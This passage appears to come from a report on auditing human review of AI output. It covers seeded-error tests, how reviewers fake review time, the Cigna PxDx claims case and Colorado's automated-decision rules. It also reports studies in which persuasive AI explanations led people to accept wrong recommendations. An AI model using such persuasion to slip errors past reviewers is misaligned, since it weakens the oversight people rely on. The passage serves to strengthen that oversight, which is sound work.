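d′, which treats suspicion as a matter of degree, can be used to estimate the size of this second effect. In a test where half the items are wrong, a reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 might reject 77% of the wrong items and 23% of the correct ones, which gives a D of 0.71. In daily work, where almost everything is correct, the same reviewer might demand much stronger evidence before rejecting an item, and so reject only 40% of the wrong items and 4% of the correct ones. D is then 0.38, although the reviewer spends the same time and is just as able to tell wrong items from correct ones.

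A trial with many seeded errors can therefore produce a credit that is almost double what it should be. Researchers often accept this risk because a realistic test would take too long. *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)* reports a related problem, that its participants read the test scans outside normal clinical practice and so probably performed differently. An organisation that can run only a test with many seeded errors should check the resulting credit against a few seeded errors in the ordinary queue.

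### Experience and the kind of mistake

In *Evaluating the effectiveness of abbreviated breast MRI (abMRI) interpretation training*, one group of readers took a median of 86 seconds per scan and another took 115. Between the first 55 scans and the next 70, the median fell by about 20 seconds in the faster group and 31 in the slower one. A minimum review time based on reviewers' first week with a new kind of item could therefore be too long a month later.

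Reviewers' expertise may matter more than the review process. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) cites research by Porter and colleagues in which expertise best predicted how many defects reviewers found, while process changes made hardly any difference.

An organisation also can't assume that someone who benefits from extra time on one task will benefit on another. Krämer, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Replicability and Generalizability of the Time on Task Effect*, gave four tests to 2,640 applicants to German medical schools. On a test with visual patterns, faster answers were generally more accurate, but slower answers were more accurate when weaker applicants faced hard items. The link between a person's time and accuracy on one test correlated only weakly (0.08 to 0.22) with the same link on another. These correlations are low partly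 because the tests measured the link imprecisely, so the true correlations may be higher.

Time may also prevent some mistakes more effectively than others. *Risk Factors for Perceptual-versus-Interpretative Errors in Diagnostic Neuroradiology* compared cases where the radiologist overlooked something with those where the radiologist saw it but misjudged it. Radiologists were reading faster when they overlooked something, at 6.0 cases per hour compared with 5.0. If an AI system starts making fewer conspicuous mistakes and more mistakes of reasoning, a longer review may help less than the old curve predicts. The study included only cases with errors, so it can't show how many errors a slower pace would prevent.

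### Persuasive explanations

The form of an AI system's explanation can affect whether people accept its mistakes. Worledge and colleagues cite experiments in which free-form explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations, and others in which evidence that people could check reduced this effect. In their own study, students with the assistant caught most of its mistakes but accepted some in cases that unaided students judged correctly.

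An explanation could speed up reviewers' search for errors but lower the maximum share of errors they catch. For example, it might point them to the relevant passages, cutting τ on the illustrative curve from 40 seconds to 25, but be so convincing that the maximum falls from 90% to 70%.

| Time spent | Detection without explanation | Detection with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 35% | 39% |
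| 60 seconds | 64% | 61% |
| 120 seconds | 84% | 69% |

In these invented figures, the explanation helps in reviews shorter than about 46 seconds and hurts in longer ones. A company that tested it only at 30 seconds would approve a feature that nearly doubles the errors missed in a two-minute review.

### Grouping items and measuring again

An organisation can reduce these problems by dividing its items into a few groups and measuring a curve for each. It should group items by features it knows before the review begins, such as their length, the number of statements to check and the specialist knowledge needed, rather than by past review times.

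Each group needs its own trial with randomly assigned time limits. Testing three groups at three limits, with 50 seeded errors for each combination, takes 450 in total. The four-person team from earlier would need about 188 working days to see them all. Most organisations therefore have time for only two or three groups, or have to run the trial in separate sessions. An item that fits none of the groups should earn no credit until someone has tested reviewers on items like it.

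The trial should also record results separately for the most important types of error. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of wrong figures and 40% of omissions. If 70% of the errors are wrong figures and the rest are omissions, overall detection is 75%. If a new AI model gets fewer figures wrong, and wrong figures fall to 40% of the errors, overall detection drops to 60%. The organisation can calculate the new rate from its existing results if the new errors are no harder to find than the old ones of the same type.

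Other changes require new measurements:

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| New AI model | Experts recheck a sample of its output and update the error rate and error mix; reviewers then take a new test with the kinds of error the experts found |
| New interface or form of explanation | Test detection at several time limits, including long ones |
| New type of error | Measure detection for that type; give it no credit until then |
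| New or newly trained reviewers | Test them separately before applying the team's curve |
| Longer or more complex items | Move them to a suitable group or create a new one |

A full trial after every small update would be too expensive, so the organisation can begin with a quick check at the current minimum review time. Suppose the model uses a detection rate of 80%. The tester places 50 seeded errors in the queue and repeats the full trial if reviewers catch 34 or fewer. This rule triggers an unnecessary trial about 3% of the time if detection is still 80%, and it detects a fall to 60% about 90% of the time. The team would need 21 working days to see 50 seeded errors, and the model should use a lower credit during that period.

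When a new tool is meant to speed up reviews, the organisation should first use it on a random half of the items. A court could give its staff the AI assistant for half of the cases and compare how many seeded defects they catch with and without it. If the staff catch about as many in 37 seconds per requirement as they previously did in 49, and the test is large enough to rule out a serious loss, the court can shorten the minimum review time.

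## Whether review time can be audited

A minimum review time is of little use to a risk model unless someone can check that reviewers keep to it. Review software can record when a reviewer opened an item and when they decided, and the time between the two is the most they can have spent reviewing it in the software. A reviewer who accepted a 400-word summary 15 seconds after opening it had read at most 60 words, at 240 words a minute. If they took five minutes to decide, they may have read the whole summary twice, or they may have been doing something else.

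Timestamps can show that a review was too short to have been careful, but not that a longer review was careful. Other records can supply some of the missing evidence, though each has limits.

| Record | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Times of opening and decision | The most time the reviewer can have spent in the window | That they were reading |
| Activity in the window | Which documents they opened and how far they scrolled | That they understood or compared them |
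| Item type and length | Roughly how long a full reading takes | How hard an error in it is to spot |
| Outcome | Which items the reviewer accepted | Whether the decision was right |
| Workload | Whether the shift had enough hours for the logged reviews | How the reviewer used those hours |

Even the upper limit is wrong if the reviewer saw the item somewhere else first. Someone who reads ten summaries on paper and then clicks through all ten will appear to have reviewed each one in two seconds. An auditor needs to know how the team works and when timing starts before rejecting short reviews.

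A minimum review time should apply only to items the reviewer accepts, because an error can get through only in an accepted item. For example, a reviewer can properly reject a blank summary after five seconds.

### Why an average is not enough

A good average review time can conceal short reviews, and for the same average, reviewers miss more errors when the times are more uneven. In the next table, three teams average 60 seconds per summary. The detection figures come from the illustrative curve and assume 200 errors in 10,000 summaries.

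| How the team spends its time | Mean | Detection probability | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s on every item | 60 s | 0.64 | 72 |
| 10 s on half, 110 s on half | 60 s | 0.41 | 117 |
| 10 s on four fifths, 260 s on one fifth | 60 s | 0.18 | 164 |

The second team gets nothing from its 10-second reviews and catches 83% of errors in its 110-second ones, which comes to 41% overall.

When the average review time is very short, the bias can be in the opposite direction. If every item gets 10 seconds, reviewers catch no errors. If half the items get 20 seconds and the other half get none, the average is the same, but reviewers catch about 10% of errors. An auditor who knows only the average can't tell whether an estimate based on it is too high or too low.

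A median doesn't solve the problem. If 45% of items get 10 seconds of review and the rest get 101, the mean is still about 60 seconds, and the median of 101 seconds looks excellent.

The auditor should instead apply the curve to each item's review time, as under a graded discount, and average the results. This requires the full distribution of review times for each item type. It also assumes that errors are equally common in short and long reviews. If reviewers hurry through the items most likely to be wrong, the true figure is lower than this average.

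### 1.2 seconds a claim

A very low average, by contrast, is informative. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported on PxDx, a claims system at the American health insurer Cigna. The system flagged claims in which the treatment did not match the diagnoses Cigna would pay for, and company doctors signed off on the denials in batches. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

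An average of 1.2 seconds per case comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time for all 300,000 denials. At that average, at most 12% of the cases can have received ten seconds or more, and at most 2% a minute or more, even if the others received no time at all. An auditor would still have to ask when the timing started, because the figure might leave out time a doctor spent on a claim before opening the batch.

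Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx is a simple sorting tool that doesn't use AI and speeds up payment for routine claims, and that the review doesn't deny anyone care because it takes place after treatment. Those points concern how much harm a wrong denial does, though it may still leave a patient with the bill, rather than whether a doctor would have noticed the error. A risk model should give no credit for doctors' sign-offs that took 1.2 seconds each.

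Patients sued in California in July 2023. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. The ruling decided only which claims the court would hear, so it did not establish how long the doctors had spent reviewing.

### Ways to fake review time

Cigna's doctors had no minimum review time to meet. Where there is a minimum, some reviewers will record the required time without doing the review, and an auditor needs a different test for each way they can do this.

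The simplest way to inflate recorded review time is to open an item and do something else. The log then shows a long review in which the reviewer never opened the source document or scrolled past the first screen. This proves little if the item fits on one screen, because a careful reader also scrolls and clicks very little, but it is strong evidence that the reviewer didn't check the item if it can't be checked without the source.

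A reviewer can also open many items at once. Suppose someone opens 30 summaries in separate tabs at 9:00 and accepts one every 30 seconds from 9:15. The windows are open for about 22 minutes on average, but the reviewer finishes all 30 by 9:29:30, so they spend an average of at most 59 seconds on each, even if they read the whole time. Counting each second only once, for the window in front, fixes this. An auditor without that data can compare the total logged time with the length of the shift. Thirty reviews that average 22 minutes add up to 11 hours, which is impossible in a six-hour day.

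Batch approval is easier to detect because dozens of decisions carry nearly the same timestamp. The auditor should divide the time since the last decision before the batch among all the items in the batch.

A built-in delay makes review time harder to audit. If the "approve" button unlocks after 60 seconds, many decisions will arrive at 61 or 62. Some of those reviewers were waiting without reading, but others had finished at 40 seconds and had to wait for the button. The auditor can estimate the size of the second group from logs that predate the delay. If 30% of reviews took less than 60 seconds then, a cluster of about 30% could be entirely honest, but a cluster of 70% would mean that people who used to take longer now stop as soon as the button unlocks.

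Reviewers who use a script to click for them tend to produce times that are too regular. Suppose a reviewer's items range from 100 to 800 words, so a full reading takes between 25 and 200 seconds, yet every review lasts between 61 and 64 seconds. The reviewer can't have read the longest items, and it's hard to see why the shortest took so long. A script could avoid this regularity by varying the delay at random, so the auditor should also check whether review time rises with item length, though a script that made the delay longer for longer items would pass that test too.

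Some faked reviews leave no trace. A reviewer could photograph the screen, ask a chatbot on their phone whether the summary looks right, and wait until the minimum time has passed. The only good way to detect this is to seed errors that the chatbot misses and check whether the reviewer catches them.

All of these tests also flag honest work. Suppose 1% of a team's reviews are fake, and a test catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the genuine ones. A team that reviews 120 items a day would get about one correct flag a day and more than two false ones, so around seven in ten flags would be false. A flag is therefore a poor reason to discipline anyone, though it is a good reason to have a colleague check the item again.

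### What monitoring costs the reviewers

A log detailed enough to expose fake reviews also records a reviewer's working day in detail, including their pauses, their slow periods and how they compare with colleagues. An employer could use it to set quotas or choose whom to dismiss, and reviewers will expect this even if the organisation promises otherwise.

Review times tell an auditor less the more an organisation uses them to judge its staff. Reviewers who fear punishment for short reviews will keep the review window open longer than they need to, and those who fear punishment for long reviews will hurry.

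More intrusive monitoring also gives diminishing returns. The software usually has to record decision times anyway, and logging which documents a reviewer opens adds a lot of evidence for a small loss of privacy. Recording every keystroke adds less, because reading involves few keystrokes. An eye tracker could show that a reviewer looked at an incorrect figure, but people can look straight at an error and miss it. For most kinds of review, an organisation would do better to log only decision times and opened documents, and put its effort into testing reviewers with seeded errors.

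The audit mostly doesn't need names. To calculate the credit, an auditor needs the share of short reviews for each type of item, and can identify reviewers by code. Names matter when the organisation compares reviewers with their own earlier pace, as it would if it credited each person's measured detection. It could leave that comparison to someone outside the reviewers' line of management and delete the raw logs after the audit.

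Reviewers can benefit from the records too. If a manager assigns 60 items that need 12 minutes each, the reviewer can use the workload log to prove that the job takes 12 hours. Without the log, a reviewer who hurried is likely to take the blame for whatever they missed.

### Colorado's "time reasonably necessary"

Colorado will soon make a reviewer's time part of a legal test. Its Automated Decision-Making Technology Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The Act applies to tools that "materially influence" important decisions, such as whether someone gets a job, a loan or a home. An employer that uses such a tool to reject someone must explain the tool's role and, in many cases, offer a human review.

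The attorney general adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the parts that matter most for human review. If a tool scores, ranks or recommends a person, and the employer looks at the result before or during the decision, the state presumes that it influenced the decision. To rebut this, the employer can offer evidence that the person who decided

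- made an independent review of substantial information other than the AI output
- had "the time reasonably necessary" to do so
- had the authority and the expertise for such a review.

The employer can also point to a decision that went against the AI output. In one of the rules' examples, a hiring manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. A manager who simply hires the top name on a ranked list cannot rebut it.

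The time clause sets no number of minutes, and it concerns the time a reviewer had available rather than the time spent. An employer could try to satisfy it with a calendar showing that a recruiter had a free afternoon for ten applications. Time logs would help with the separate item about an independent review, where it matters whether the recruiter used the afternoon. The same distinction applies when someone asks for a human review after a rejection. Staney reports that the employer must complete this review within 45 days and without help from AI, but a review lasting four seconds could still meet that deadline.

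An employer could still make "reasonably necessary" more concrete by estimating the reading time. Suppose a recruiter has three hours for 200 applications of 500 words each. Reading them all at 240 words a minute would take about seven hours, so the employer would struggle to argue that the recruiter had time to review each one independently. This calculation can only identify impossible workloads, and can't establish that seven hours would have been enough.

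Colorado's mention of time is unusual. California's rules on automated decisions, which take effect on the same day, have a test of human involvement that doesn't mention time. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the test's three parts: the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

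Business groups objected to Colorado's presumption while it was still in draft. The October version applied when the reviewer had seen the output and the decision was consistent with it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued for the US Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer may reach the same conclusion independently. The statistical point is sound. If a tool is right 95% of the time and an independent reviewer is right 90% of the time, they will agree on 86% of yes-or-no decisions.

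The presumption in the adopted rules, as Staney quotes them, is based on the reviewer having seen the output, so Crenshaw's independent reviewer would still have to produce evidence. That is a burden, but a risk model should also count a review only when there is evidence for it, because an agreement looks the same whether the reviewer checked the item or copied the answer.

Disagreements between reviewers and a tool are limited evidence of careful review. Suppose the tool is wrong in 2% of cases and reviewers catch 80% of its errors, so they correctly overrule it in 1.6% of cases. If they never reject a correct output, there is a 45% chance that 50 decisions will include no disagreements. The absence of disagreements becomes suspicious only after about 200 decisions, when its probability falls to 4%. The presence of disagreements doesn't prove careful review either, because reviewers could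 produce them by rejecting outputs at random.

Other critics thought the drafts were too weak. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two other advocacy groups called them a positive step but warned that organisations could use several provisions to avoid responsibility. In a comment summarised in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill asks for records, made at the time of the decision, of what the reviewer actually considered. These records would be the most valuable addition for an auditor. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, included a sample letter telling a student that a human reviewer "verified the outcome" of a scholarship decision. Nobody can check that claim without a record of what the reviewer looked at.

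It's unclear when the state will begin to enforce any of this. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and organisations have 60 days to fix a violation. Business groups complained about the [tight timetable](#), and Crenshaw asked for a delay of at least twelve months.

 The attorney general's office replied that it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapt, which Crenshaw objects is not binding.

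A lawsuit may delay enforcement further. Elon Musk's AI company xAI challenged Colorado's 2024 AI law, which the new Act replaces. In April, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) gave xAI until 28 days after the final adoption of rules, including rules under a replacement law, to ask for an injunction. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the order protects organisations from penalties for violations up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. If the adoption on 19 November counts as final, xAI has until 17 December, but Staney wrote in early December that the rules were not yet final.

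Staney treats the order as a hold on the new Act, but the Denver Gazette described it as covering alleged violations of the 2024 law, so the order's scope may be open to dispute. Either way, no employer has yet had to prove how much time a reviewer had, and the meaning of "reasonably necessary" will remain uncertain until the state or a court applies it.

### A worked audit rule

An organisation that wants a number can derive one from its own risk model. Suppose a team reviews 10,000 summaries a month, 2% of which contain an error. The organisation can tolerate undetected errors in at most 0.8% of summaries, so reviewers must catch at least 60% of the errors. The minimum review time is 60 seconds. Tests support a credit of 0.64 for reviews that meet the minimum, and shorter reviews get no credit.

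If a share s of the reviews is too short, the credit for the month is 0.64 × (1 − s). More generally, with C as the credit for a full review and D* as the detection the risk model needs, the largest share that may fall short is

s = 1 − D*/C

Here that is 1 − 0.60/0.64, or 6.25%, which allows 625 short reviews a month. The organisation has this margin only because it set the minimum slightly above 54 seconds, the time at which reviewers reach 60% detection. With a minimum of 54 seconds and a credit of 0.60, it could not allow any short reviews.

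The auditor classifies a review as short if the reviewer accepted the summary and either spent less than 60 seconds on it, counting each second once, or never opened the source. The number of short reviews then determines the credit.

| Share of short reviews | Credit for the month | Estimated escapes per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.64 | 72 |
| 6.25% | 0.60 | 80 |
| 15% | 0.54 | 91 |
| 30% | 0.45 | 110 |
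| 50% | 0.32 | 136 |

The software can apply this test to every review, but some fake reviews will pass it. The auditor should therefore check a random sample of the reviews that passed, for instance by comparing the reviewer's notes with the source. Suppose 2% of the month's reviews were short according to the log, and the auditor finds 6 fakes in a sample of 300 from the rest. The share of fakes among those remaining reviews could be as high as 3.9%, the upper 95% confidence limit. Together, the short and fake reviews make up at most 5.8% of the total, and the month passes. If the auditor had found 2 fakes in a sample of 100, the rate would be the same but the upper limit would be about 6.2%. The total could then be 8%, and the month would fail.

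The limit has to apply to each important type of item separately. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 summaries concern urgent cases, and the only short reviews that month are of 300 of these urgent summaries. Overall, 3% of reviews are short, which is well within the limit. But 60% of the urgent-case reviews are short, and the credit should be 0.26.

When too many reviews are short, the organisation can lower the credit or repeat some of the reviews. If 15% are short, that is 1,500 reviews, 875 more than the limit allows. Reviewing 875 summaries again for a minute each takes between 14 and 15 hours and brings the credit back to 0.60. This prevents harm only if the summaries have not taken effect yet. Otherwise the second review can find errors to correct, but the organisation should keep the lower credit in that month's risk estimate. It should also use the lower credit the following month, until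 a new audit finds that the share of short reviews is back within the limit.

With a graded discount, the auditor averages the credits for each review instead of using the count. The combined rule from earlier rises from zero credit at 15 seconds to 0.71 at two minutes. Under that rule, a team that spends 10 seconds on half of its items and 110 seconds on the rest earns an average credit of 0.34. Applying the rule to the team's average review time of 60 seconds would give 0.50.

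Both calculations depend on an up-to-date test with seeded errors. If a new test supports a credit of only 0.50 for a 60-second review, the team misses the required 0.60 even in a month with no short reviews.
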